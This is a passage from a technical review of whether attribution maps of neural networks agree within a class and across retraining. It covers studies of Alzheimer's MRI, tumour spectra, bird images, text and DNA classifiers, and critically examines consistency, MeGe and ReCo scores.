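Thirty patients form 435 pairs, but treating those pairs as independent can make the results look more precise than they are. Some datasets also include repeated scans of the same person. Böhle and colleagues, for example, tested their network on 172 scans from 60 people. Pairs of scans from one person should not count towards $W$, because their maps will usually be similar whatever the diagnosis. To test whether a gap could have arisen by chance, researchers can shuffle the diagnoses among the people many times and recalculate the gap each time.

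### Patients and healthy people

Böhle and colleagues used a test set of 30 Alzheimer's patients and 30 healthy controls. The average LRP map had much more relevance for patients than for controls. The average guided backpropagation maps were similar for the two groups, and controls had the higher average in some regions, including the white matter and the cerebellum. The two groups' distributions of relevance density also overlapped heavily for guided backpropagation, but not for LRP.

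Part of this difference arises because LRP distributes the Alzheimer's score over the voxels, so a healthy person with a low score receives little relevance in total. If patients had five times as much total relevance, every region would have a gain of 5 even if the pattern were identical in both groups. The locations of the largest gains are more informative. They were in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, which Alzheimer's disease is known to damage.

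Scans of healthy people that the network misclassified as patients had less relevance than scans of real patients, but in generally similar regions, which suggests that the network detected weaker signs of the same kind. Guided backpropagation gave its highest values to misclassified scans, probably because their classification was uncertain and small changes could have altered it. Its average map for a class therefore partly reflects how uncertain the classifications in that class were.

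Dyrba and colleagues used more data and nearly the same LRP rule, with z⁺ in the convolutional layers and epsilon in the fully connected ones. They trained on 663 people and tested on 1,655 others from three separate cohorts. They describe the average maps, which highlighted the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus, middle temporal gyrus and part of the cingulate cortex, as highly consistent between cohorts. The training cohort had 189 Alzheimer's patients and one of the test cohorts had 104. Averages over groups of that size would have a cosine similarity of about 0.94 even if individual maps had an average similarity of only 0.1. The agreement shows that the network's average behaviour carried over to new patients, but not how similar the individual patients' maps were.

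They also compared the relevance in each person's hippocampus with its volume. In one test cohort of 474 people, the correlation was −0.87, so people with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. This supports the premise that the map follows the evidence, but the correlation pools healthy people, people with MCI and Alzheimer's patients. Volume and relevance both differ between these groups, which would create a correlation even if the two were unrelated within each group. Relevance in the whole brain correlated with hippocampal volume at −0.62, which gives some idea of how strong this general effect was. The stronger correlation for relevance in the hippocampus suggests the maps also had some local accuracy.

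In the same cohort, hippocampal volume alone ranked a randomly chosen Alzheimer's patient above a randomly chosen healthy person 94% of the time, and the network's score did so 95% of the time. The patients apparently shared one strong piece of evidence, but the correlation between relevance and volume still ranged from −0.88 to −0.44 across ten networks trained on overlapping parts of the data.

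### Tumours measured in two laboratories

Etmann and colleagues studied a case in which a network learned the wrong evidence. Two laboratories, in Bremen and Trier, measured tissue from 99 patients with breast cancer and 84 with ovarian cancer. The researchers trained networks on spectra from one laboratory and tested them on the other's spectra, which came from different patients. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' accuracies, was 37.3%, which is worse than guessing.

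The average LRP maps suggested a possible reason, which is that the network had learned differences in the background signal. Only a few molecules should distinguish the tumours, so the relevance should have appeared as isolated peaks, but it covered long stretches of the spectrum. The breast and ovarian samples were on separate slides, so any difference in preparation coincided with the type of cancer. Within one laboratory, such a difference could produce maps that are alike within each class and different between classes. A large gap between $W$ and $B$ would then be evidence of how the network separates the classes, but it would be misleading as evidence of how the cancers differ.

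To discourage this, they added a penalty on the relevance map $R$ to the training objective:

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda_1 \sum_d |R_d| + \lambda_2 \sum_d R_d^2 .$$

The absolute values push most scores towards zero. The squares reduce the tendency to keep only one of several correlated peaks, which matters because one molecule usually produces a group of correlated peaks. The relevant positions can still differ between spectra, unlike in a method that removes the same inputs from every spectrum. Balanced accuracy rose to 77.4%, slightly above the 75.5% of a linear model that used only selected peaks.

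They then calculated the cosine similarity between the average map of one laboratory's training spectra and the average map of the other's test spectra. It was considerably higher with the penalty than without it. Average maps agree easily, so the lower values without the penalty are a clear sign that those networks responded differently to the new laboratory's data. The higher values are weaker evidence, because the penalty acts directly on the maps and might make them similar without making them medically correct. The gain in accuracy is independent support. For one highly relevant peak, they also checked individual spectra and found fairly consistent relevance within each class.

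For medical data, these results are a reason to calculate $W$ from pairs of patients measured in different laboratories or on different scanners. Similarity that disappears in these pairs probably came from the equipment.

### Differences between patients

Suppose ten patients have relevance only in the temporal lobe and ten others only in the frontal lobe, with identical maps inside each group. The average map shows relevance in both lobes, which no patient's map does. The mean similarity over all pairs is 0.47, the same as in a class where every two patients are moderately alike. A histogram of the pairwise similarities would distinguish the two classes, because the first would have values only at 0 and 1 and the second would have a single peak near 0.47.

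Böhle and colleagues found large differences of this kind. Among the patients to whom the network gave an Alzheimer's probability above 90%, they picked the two whose regional relevance densities differed most. One had high relevance in the hippocampus, the amygdala and neighbouring parts of the temporal lobe, and the other mainly in the frontal lobe and the superior temporal gyrus. This extreme pair doesn't show how much patients typically differ, but relevance density also varied much more among patients in general than among controls. They suggest that the network may have learned to recognise subtypes of the disease.

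Some of the variation has an anatomical basis. Among correctly classified patients, relevance in the hippocampus correlated with its volume at −0.560 for LRP, compared with 0.096 for guided backpropagation. Volume accounts for about 31% of the variation in LRP relevance there. This test is stricter than the one in which Dyrba and colleagues found −0.87, because all these patients had the same diagnosis and the same prediction. The LRP correlation weakened to −0.361 when β was 1, so the choice of LRP rule affects how well differences between maps match differences between patients.

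More recent research uses these differences to predict how patients will fare. In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025) summarised LRP relevance by region and grouped people by relevance, regional volume and cortical thickness. The grouping itself did not use diagnoses. Of 525 Alzheimer's patients, 63 (12%) fell into the group of mostly healthy people. Of the people with MCI, 612 fell into that group and 503 into the other. Scores on a standard memory and thinking test fell by 0.02 points a year in the mostly healthy group and by 0.54 in the other. The differences within a diagnosis therefore seem to carry medical information, although volume and thickness also contributed to the grouping. Before grouping people, Singh and colleagues had also selected the measurements most informative about diagnosis, which makes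 some match between groups and diagnoses likely.

Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, applied eleven attribution methods to two kinds of network and found that the average score in a person's map helped to predict which people with MCI would develop dementia. The score could not have improved the prediction if everyone with MCI had the same map. Differences in maps within a class can therefore be useful, even though they lower $W$.

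Recordings of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp (EEG) are also aligned, because each position stands for an electrode or a moment in time. *Reduced Neural Distinctiveness of Speech Representations in the Middle-Aged Brain* (2025) averaged the absolute relevance over speech sounds and 20 repetitions into one map per participant. This suits comparisons between people but removes the variation within and between classes of sound. *Gaussian Connectivity-Driven EEG Imaging for Deep Learning-Based Motor Imagery Classification* (2025) kept the classes apart and found that the important electrodes differed between people imagining the same movement. However, each person had a separately trained network, so the differences may come from the people, the networks or both. Training several networks per person would show how much of the variation comes from training alone.

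## Maps within a class when the inputs are not aligned

Photographs, texts and DNA sequences are usually not aligned the way registered brain scans are. Fel and colleagues describe two ways that comparing maps element by element can then go wrong. Two maps can overlap because the network used the same pixels, even though those pixels showed different features. They can also have no pixels in common even though the network used the same feature, because the object has moved, turned or changed size.

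Suppose a network recognises two dogs by an ear, which is at the top left of one photograph and at the top right of the other. The two attribution maps don't overlap, so their cosine similarity is 0. In a third photograph, the network recognises a dog by a patch of grass at the top left. That map can have a similarity of 1 with the first, although the evidence is different. Comparing within-class with between-class similarity doesn't solve the problem, because the same errors affect both figures.

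Fel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only maps of the same photograph, from networks trained on different parts of the data. Every map in a class can be stable across these networks even when the class contains two kinds of evidence, as with the handwritten zeros that a network recognised partly by colour and partly by shape. Stability therefore does not ensure that maps of correctly classified images in one class show similar evidence, such as the black fur around a panda's eyes, although Fel and colleagues expect it to.

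### Clusters of maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. It sorts the maps of a class into groups instead of reducing them to one average similarity. As Delzer and Bender describe it, the researcher first computes an LRP map $h_i$ for every image and often shrinks the maps, which makes the analysis faster and more robust. The next step is to calculate the similarity of each pair, for example as

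$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and to set it to zero unless one map is among the nearest neighbours of the other. The parameter σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, two maps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two maps at a distance of 4 have one of 0.0003.

These similarities form a matrix $S$, from which the researcher computes

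$$L = I - D^{-1}S,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of $S$. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues provide a few coordinates for each map, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups the maps by these coordinates. To see why this works, suppose the maps form two groups with no similarity between them. $L$ then has two eigenvalues of zero, and their eigenvectors are constant within each group, so all maps of one group land on the same point.

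In the best-known finding, a classifier recognised some photographs of horses by a copyright tag in the corner instead of by the shape of the horse. Low average similarity between the maps in such a class can reveal that the network has more than one strategy. High similarity among the maps for the tagged photographs is a sign of a fault, namely that the network relies on the tag.

The alignment objection still partly applies to SpRAy, since it normally measures the distance between maps pixel by pixel. A tag that always sits in the same corner produces a tight cluster, but horses can be anywhere in the picture, so a network that used only their heads might produce one cluster for heads on the left and another for heads on the right. Somebody therefore has to look at the clusters before interpreting them as strategies. Shrinking the maps reduces the effect of small shifts. Delzer and Bender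 also suggest using maps from deeper layers, where the network is more likely to represent overlapping features, such as the colour and texture of a background, in separate channels.

Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They compared methods for correcting networks that rely on shortcuts, using small datasets in which the shortcut almost always accompanied one class. Most of these methods require each image to be labelled for whether it contains the shortcut. Delzer and Bender ran them once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, and found that SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the usual shortcut. A handful of unusual maps may not form a visible cluster, so finding only one cluster is weak evidence that the network has only one strategy. Still, they knew of no broadly suitable alternative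 to SpRAy for producing the labels, apart from labelling the images by hand. The most consistently effective correction, counterfactual knowledge distillation, does not need such labels. It adds altered copies of the training images that remove the link between the shortcut and the class.

### Comparing neurons instead of pixels

Another approach is to describe each map by the neurons it corresponds to. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues did this for photographs of birds in *Less is More* (2024). They used concept relevance propagation, a version of LRP that produces a separate map for each neuron by sending relevance only through that neuron. The map for a neuron that responds to white wing stripes should mark the stripes wherever they are in the picture.

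Their network could produce about 8,000 such maps for one photograph. They kept the maps of the 300 most relevant neurons and combined them into ten summary maps with non-negative matrix factorisation. Taking the maps of the ten most relevant neurons instead worked less well because these often marked the same feature. They calculated the cosine similarity between each summary map and each of the 300 neuron maps of the same photograph. The resulting 300 numbers are a profile of the summary map, and profiles from different photographs can be compared because the neurons are the same.

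Two-pixel images illustrate this. In one photograph, the wing stripe is in the left pixel and the belly is in the right one. In another, the bird faces the other way, so the two are swapped. One neuron responds to the stripe and another to the belly. The map of the stripe is (1, 0) in the first photograph and (0, 1) in the second. Its profile is (1, 0) in both, because it matches the stripe neuron and not the belly neuron.

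| Map in the second photograph | Pixel similarity to the first stripe map | Profile similarity to the first stripe map |
|---|---|---|
| Wing stripe | 0 | 1 |
| Belly | 1 | 0 |

The pixel comparison makes both of the errors that Fel and colleagues describe. The profile comparison avoids them but assumes that each neuron responds to the same feature in every photograph.

Kondapaneni and colleagues trained their network on 200 species and examined five that people often confuse, using 60 photographs of each. For each species, an annotator marked two to four features that a field guide lists as distinctive. When the researchers clustered the profiles, one or two clusters per species matched these features well. The matched features included the white wing stripes of the Bohemian waxwing, the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing and the black head stripes of the white-throated sparrow. The same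 visual features therefore recurred across photographs, even though the birds were in different positions.

Some clusters were harder to interpret. The beak and striped crown of the white-crowned sparrow appeared together in one cluster, although they are separate features in the field guide. A cedar waxwing cluster seemed to match a remark that these birds perch at the tips of thin branches. Kondapaneni and colleagues consider this a sensible feature, but the cluster also suggests that the network may use the background. Their clustering algorithm discards maps that resemble no others, so the clusters may make a species' maps look more uniform than they are.

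Kondapaneni and colleagues did not calculate an overall similarity for each class, but their data would allow it. Each photograph also has a list of 300 relevance values, one per neuron, and the average similarity of these lists within a class would measure same-class similarity without using positions. They decided against clustering the lists because they wanted to group individual features, not whole photographs, but comparing whole photographs is appropriate for a class score. Using the lists to measure stability after retraining would require an extra step, because neuron 57 in one run may not have the same role as neuron 57 in the next.

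Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020), in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, compare images by their neuron activations instead of attribution maps. For each neuron, they record the activations that the training images of a class produce and fit two bell curves to them. A new image receives a binary code that marks which neurons have activations near the centre of one of these curves, and the distance between two images is the number of positions at which their codes differ. This can find images that a network processes in similar ways. However, a neuron can be active without influencing the class score, so similar codes are weaker evidence than similar relevance profiles that the network classified two images for the same reason.

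### Human ratings

People can recognise a wing in any position, so researchers can also ask them whether maps mark the same part. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed participants five correctly classified photographs of one bird species, each with its map. They rated how far they agreed that the maps focused on the same or similar parts of the bird, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each survey had 24 questions and about 20 to 25 respondents, who knew about machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

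| Method | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 3.92 | 1.00 |
| Gradient SHAP | 3.90 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.82 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.80 | 1.06 |
| Gradient | 3.79 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 3.71 | 0.95 |
| DeepLIFT | 3.36 | 1.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 1.13 |

FullGrad, which adds the contributions of the network's biases to those of the input, was clearly ahead, and 61% of its ratings were the highest possible. The methods in second to sixth place are too close together to rank with confidence. Grad-CAM came last, although pixel-based comparisons favor coarse maps like its own. The survey did not include LRP.

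A high rating does not show that the network used the same part of every bird, because a method that simply outlined the bird would also produce consistent maps, whatever the network had learned. Another experiment by Samuel and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that FullGrad does this. Participants saw a photograph of an animal and the maps for the network's four highest-scoring classes, and tried to pick the map for the true class. They were right 23.7% of the time with FullGrad, about as often as by guessing, compared with 43.9% with Grad-CAM. This experiment used a different network and different animals, so the comparison is only suggestive. A more informative test would mix photographs of several species in the rating task and check whether the ratings fell.

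### Texts that a model processes alike

With *dataset consistency*, Atanasova and colleagues give up the expectation that all maps in a class should be similar. They ask instead whether inputs that a model processes in similar ways also receive similar maps. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, calculate two distances for each pair of texts $x_i$ and $x_j$. One is the distance between the activations $h$ of the model, and the other is the distance between the attribution maps. The score is the Spearman correlation of the two over many pairs:

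$$\rho\Big(d\big(h(x_i),h(x_j)\big),\; d\big(A(f,x_i),A(f,x_j)\big)\Big).$$

If three pairs have activation distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and map distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the score is 1 because both distances rank the pairs in the same order.

This definition allows a model to use several strategies within a class. When a model handles two texts differently, their activations should be far apart, so their maps can be far apart without lowering the score. A method that gave every text the same map would not benefit, because the distances between its maps would all be zero and could not vary with the distances between activations. Atanasova and colleagues also define a related score for models from different training runs.

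They tested three kinds of model on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and judging the sentiment of tweets. To include both similar and dissimilar texts, they took the 2,000 pairs with the most words in common and 2,000 random pairs from the rest. The table shows results for the versions of the gradient methods that discard the sign of each word's score. The CNN is a convolutional network, and the LSTM reads the text word by word.

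| Model and task | Random scores | LIME | Shapley values | Occlusion | Gradient | Gradient times input | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, sentence pairs | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Transformer, reviews | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, tweets | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| CNN, sentence pairs | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
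| CNN, reviews | 0.12 | 0.40 | −0.43 | −0.36 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| LSTM, sentence pairs | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LSTM, reviews | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.43 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Atanasova and colleagues describe the correlations as low to moderate, and none exceeds 0.43. No method is reliably best. For the CNN on film reviews, the gradient scores 0.43 and Shapley values score −0.43, so the two methods order the same pairs in nearly opposite ways relative to the activations. Random scores reach 0.13, so small positive values are not evidence of consistency. Scores also depend on how the values for each word are combined. For the Transformer on sentence pairs, averaging them with their signs raises the gradient's score from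 0.03 to 0.38.

The measure may partly explain these low values. Subtracting one text's map from another's compares words by position, so two reviews in which the word "boring" decides the outcome can have distant maps if it is the third word in one and the twelfth in the other. The film reviews contain 835 words or word fragments on average, so many such mismatches are possible. The activations also include features that the model detects but does not use. Applying the score to same-class similarity would also require restricting the pairs to texts of one class.

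### Short patterns in DNA

Position is simpler to deal with in DNA, because the important patterns consist of letters. Proteins attach to short stretches of DNA called motifs, which can occur almost anywhere in a sequence. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022) proposes two scores that measure whether the same patterns recur in the important parts of many maps.

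Their *k-mer* score uses strings of six letters. For each sequence, they keep the 10% of positions with the highest attribution and add two letters to the end of each continuous stretch. They then count the six-letter strings in these stretches over all sequences. If $p(w)$ is the frequency of the string $w$ there and $q(w)$ is its frequency in the sequences as a whole, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

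$$\sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)} .$$

The score is high if the maps repeatedly mark the same few motifs. It is near zero if they mark random positions, because the marked strings are then no different from the rest.

The other score, *k-attr-mean*, uses the attribution values themselves. It averages the values for the four DNA letters over windows of three positions and represents each average as a direction in space. If the same patterns recur, many of these directions cluster tightly. The score measures how much the distribution of directions differs from a blurred version of itself. Neither score depends on where in the sequence a pattern occurs.

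Majdandzic and colleagues tested both consistency scores on artificial sequences of 200 letters with motifs at known positions. They trained 390 networks and kept the 327 that classified the sequences well. For each network, they divided the average attribution at the motifs by the average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere. This signal-to-noise ratio varied widely and was unrelated to accuracy on the test sequences, so a good classifier did not necessarily have good maps. Both consistency scores tended to rise with the ratio.

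How well they did so is less clear. Majdandzic and colleagues list average results for 26 combinations of architecture and training method. Across these averages, the correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio comes to about 0.38 for the k-mer score and 0.83 for k-attr-mean. Much of the k-attr-mean correlation arises because networks with an exponential function in the first layer had both higher scores and cleaner maps than those with ReLU. The correlation is about 0.64 within the exponential group and only about 0.11 within the ReLU group. K-attr-mean could therefore help to choose between these two designs, but it would be a poor guide to choosing among ordinary ReLU networks.

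Majdandzic and colleagues also examined 26 existing networks that predict how accessible different parts of human DNA are to proteins. The best predictors again did not have the most consistent maps. The network with the most accurate predictions had a k-attr-mean score of 0.257, compared with 0.613 for the network with the highest score, whose predictions were considerably worse. The two scores could also rank the same network very differently. One version of a network called Basset had the lowest k-mer score and the second-highest k-attr-mean score. Nobody knows the correct map for these sequences, so the researchers judged by eye that maps with higher scores showed known motifs more clearly.

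Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge that a network that learns a few patterns well can score higher than one that learns many. For example, suppose all 4,096 possible strings of six letters are equally common in the sequences. If one network's maps mark only 8 of them, equally often, the k-mer formula gives a score of $\log(4096/8) \approx 6.2$. If another network correctly uses 64 strings, also equally often, its score is only $\log(4096/64) \approx 4.2$. They suggest adding a separate measure of how varied the patterns are.

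### Checking clusters against class labels

In 2018, Honegger proposed an explicit test for one pattern per class, which clusters the maps and checks whether the clusters match the class labels. Maps that reflect what distinguishes the classes should separate them, but a model may use two strategies for the same class, and accurate maps then have to show both.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 handwritten zeros, 50 red and 50 white, and 100 handwritten ones, all white. A network recognises the red zeros by colour and the other digits by shape. Suppose also that the maps based on colour differ more from the rest than the maps of white zeros differ from those of ones. With one cluster per class, a faithful method would produce one cluster of the 50 red zeros and another of the 50 white zeros and 100 ones. If each cluster is labelled with its most common digit, 150 of the 200 maps (75%) are labelled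 correctly. A method that ignores the network and traces each digit's outline would separate the zeros from the ones and could reach 100%. The criterion would rank this unfaithful method higher because the faithful one reveals the network's reliance on colour.

Allowing more clusters than classes removes this penalty. With three clusters, the red zeros, the white zeros and the ones can each have their own cluster, and all 200 maps match. But the match improves automatically as the number of clusters grows, and is perfect when every map is its own cluster, so the researcher needs a reference level. Shuffling the labels and repeating the calculation with the same number of clusters would provide one. Even then, maps that traced the outlines of the digits would match the labels perfectly, so a good match cannot show that a map is faithful.

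## Scores for stability under retraining

Measuring stability under retraining avoids the alignment problem because it always compares two maps of the same input. The average similarity over all pairs of models in a pool would be a usable score. Several research groups have proposed alternatives that each measure something slightly different and can give conflicting results for the same pool.

### Telling two models' maps apart

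Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measure how easily a classifier can tell which of two models produced a map. They compute maps of the test inputs under both models and label each map with the model it came from. They then train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label. If its accuracy is $M$, the separability of the two models is $2|M-0.5|$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it is always right. The consistency of the pool is

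$$C = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\lvert M_{(a,b)}-0.5\rvert ,$$

where α is the number of pairs of models, as Watson and colleagues explain on a conference poster. For two networks trained on handwritten digits from different seeds, $M$ was 0.973. Their separability is 0.946, so a pool of just these two networks has a consistency of 0.054.

Watson and colleagues chose a classifier because they thought cosine similarity and related measures would miss small but important changes. They also tried two statistical tests, but these gave a p-value of zero for every pair of different networks, which shows that the maps differ but not by how much.

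Most of their models classified handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The others detected oedema (fluid in the lungs) in a set of 77,483 chest X-rays. Between runs, the researchers changed the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate, which is the share of neurons switched off at random during training. Changing the dropout rate goes beyond retraining with the same settings, but consistency was similarly low whichever of the three they changed.

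| Model | Data | Attribution method | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 | 98.1% |
| Small convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 0.03 | 98.3% |
| Larger convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 | 99.0% |
| Larger convolutional network | Digits | Integrated gradients | 0 | 99.0% |
| GaborNet | Digits | SHAP | 0 | 95.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Digits | SHAP | 0 | 99.4% |
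| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 0.94 | 94.1% |
| ADP ensemble | Digits | SHAP | 0.22 | 99.1% |
| Hyperensemble | Digits | Integrated gradients | 0 | 99.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 75.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 75.7% |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 0.34 | 80.8% |

The paper's summary contrasts a consistency of about 33% for deep networks with 94% for kernel methods, which classify an input by comparing it with training examples. However, the 33% comes from X-rays and the 94% from a support vector machine on digits. On digits alone, the gap is larger still, because no single deep network exceeded 0.07. The support vector machine's high score is unsurprising, because its training problem has one best solution, so every seed should lead to nearly the same model. The result shows that the score is high for near-identical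 models, but not that kernel methods rely on better evidence.

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which might average out their differences. The ADP ensemble of ten ResNets scored 0.22, compared with 0 for a single ResNet-18, but the X-ray ensemble scored hardly any higher than a single model. The paper gives the X-ray ensemble's score as 0.3367 overall and 0.3667 for changes of seed. These values should be the same because only the seed was changed, so one is probably a misprint.

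Watson and colleagues blame these low values on the models rather than the attribution methods. Consistency was only weakly related to two measures of explanation quality, with correlations of 0.4 and −0.3. They also compared the layers of digit classifiers trained from different seeds. The final layers were similar, but the convolutional layers were very different. This suggests that the networks reached similar outputs in different ways, but their score doesn't measure how much the maps changed as a result.

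Even a negligible difference can reduce the consistency to 0. Suppose a retrained network's maps equal the original maps with 0.001 added to every score. Suppose also that the corner pixels, which are black in every digit image, always score zero in the original maps. A linear classifier can then use one corner pixel to identify which network produced each map. $M$ is 1 and the consistency is 0, the same as for two networks that use entirely different parts of each digit. Yet the Pearson correlation between the two maps of every image is exactly 1. In practice, a logistic regression that penalises large weights might fail to detect such a small offset unless the researcher rescales each pixel's scores.

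A score of 0 for ResNet-18 therefore means that its maps differ systematically, though the difference may be large or small. The score is also of little use for telling which pairs differ most once $M$ is close to 1. Among six pairs of digit classifiers, $M$ ranged only from 0.973 to 0.979, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

The score can also miss a large change. Suppose the original network relies on the left half of one image and the right half of another, and the retrained network does the reverse. Both networks produce the same two maps, so the classifier does no better than chance and the consistency is 1, even though the two maps of each image do not overlap. This happens because the classifier's input does not indicate which maps belong to the same image. Watson and colleagues' general definition compares the two maps of each image, but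 their classifier version does not.

Another problem is that Watson and colleagues describe $M$ as training accuracy, which is measured on the same maps the classifier learned from. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels. With 1,000 maps of 224 × 224 pixels, it could perfectly separate two sets of random noise drawn from the same distribution, and the consistency would be 0. They also mention 10-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on nine tenths of the data and usually tests on the rest. Their X-ray result of 0.33 corresponds to an average $M$ of about 0.83, which is more typical of a test on new maps or of a restricted classifier than of an unrestricted fit to so many pixels.

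Accuracy on new maps is the better choice, provided that both maps of an image are on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise, if the models are nearly identical, the classifier may learn the wrong label for a test map from its near-copy in the training set. Its accuracy can then fall below 0.5, and the absolute value in the formula would count this as a difference between the models.

### MeGe and ReCo

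Fel and colleagues change the training data between runs. They divide the data into five parts, or folds, and train five models, each on four of the folds. For an image $x$ in fold $i$, they compare the map of model $i$, which was not trained on that fold, with the maps of the four other models, which were. This excludes comparisons between two models trained on the image, whose maps might be similar only because both models memorised it. Any two models share only three of their four training folds, so a low score can come from the different data as well as from the random elements of training.

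Each comparison produces a distance, for which they use one minus the absolute Spearman correlation. The distance goes into the set $S^{=}$ if both models classify the image correctly, and into $S^{\neq}$ if only one does. They ignore images that both models get wrong. The mean generalizability, MeGe, uses only the first set:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \left(1+\frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta\in S^{=}}\delta\right)^{-1} .$$

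If the absolute correlations average 0.6, the mean distance is 0.4 and MeGe is $1/1.4 \approx 0.71$.

The relative consistency, ReCo, measures whether the maps differ more when the models disagree about the label. Fel and colleagues argue that the same explanation should not support two contradictory predictions. They look for a threshold γ that best separates the two sets, with the smaller distances in $S^{=}$ and the larger ones in $S^{\neq}$:

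$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\; \mathrm{TPR}(\gamma)+\mathrm{TNR}(\gamma)-1 .$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation. They present this score as the best balanced accuracy, where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates.

The experiments tested both scores on 50 ImageNet classes with ResNet-50 networks, and on smaller CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18 networks. One of the attribution methods was RISE, which covers random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each mask by the score the model gives to the masked image.

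| Method | ImageNet MeGe | ImageNet ReCo | CIFAR-10 MeGe | CIFAR-10 ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Gradient times input | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RISE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, had the highest MeGe at 0.82, and Grad-CAM had the highest ReCo at 0.64. RISE and Grad-CAM were both faithful on ImageNet, so Fel and colleagues preferred RISE for its better MeGe and ReCo scores. They also report that 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change faster than their input, scored higher with most methods.

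Some of the printed MeGe values are impossible under the printed formula. The distance is one minus an absolute correlation, so it is at most 1 and MeGe is at least $1/(1+1)=0.5$. A value of 0.40 implies a mean distance of 1.5, and 0.36 implies about 1.78. Even without the absolute value, the distance for SmoothGrad on ImageNet would require an implausible average rank correlation of −0.78 between two models that both classify the image correctly. The value of 0.50 for gradient times input is possible but would mean no correlation, although Fel and colleagues say that multiplying by the input inflates MeGe. The numbers would be more plausible as plain averages of the absolute correlations, but Fel and colleagues don't describe them that way. The order of the methods may still be informative, though converting the values back into correlations is unsafe.

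ReCo has a similar problem. Fel and colleagues define TPR as the share of the distances below the threshold that come from $S^{=}$. This is a positive predictive value, whereas a true positive rate would be the share of the distances in $S^{=}$ that lie below the threshold. Their TNR is likewise a negative predictive value. Predictive values depend on how often the models disagree, although Fel and colleagues say that these rates make ReCo independent of the models' accuracy.

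Suppose 80% of the distances in $S^{=}$ fall below a threshold and 80% of those in $S^{\neq}$ fall above it. The usual rates give a score of 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, whatever the sizes of the two sets. The printed definition gives 720/740 + 80/260 − 1 ≈ 0.28 if $S^{=}$ has 900 distances and $S^{\neq}$ has 100, but 0.6 if each has 500. The maps separate the two sets equally well in both examples, but the more accurate models, which have the 900/100 split, score lower.

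ReCo can also be high by chance because it takes the maximum over all thresholds. Suppose the 900 and 100 distances come from the same distribution, so the maps give no information about whether the models agree. The largest distance then has a one in ten chance of belonging to $S^{\neq}$. If it does, a threshold just below it gives a TNR of 1/1 and a TPR of 900/999, so ReCo is at least 0.90. With the usual definitions of TPR and TNR, the same threshold would score only 0.01.

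The assumption behind ReCo can also be wrong for a good attribution method. Two models may use the same evidence and disagree only because one requires slightly more of it. Their maps should then be similar, but this similarity lowers ReCo. Maps in $S^{\neq}$ may also differ only because each explains the label its own model chose.

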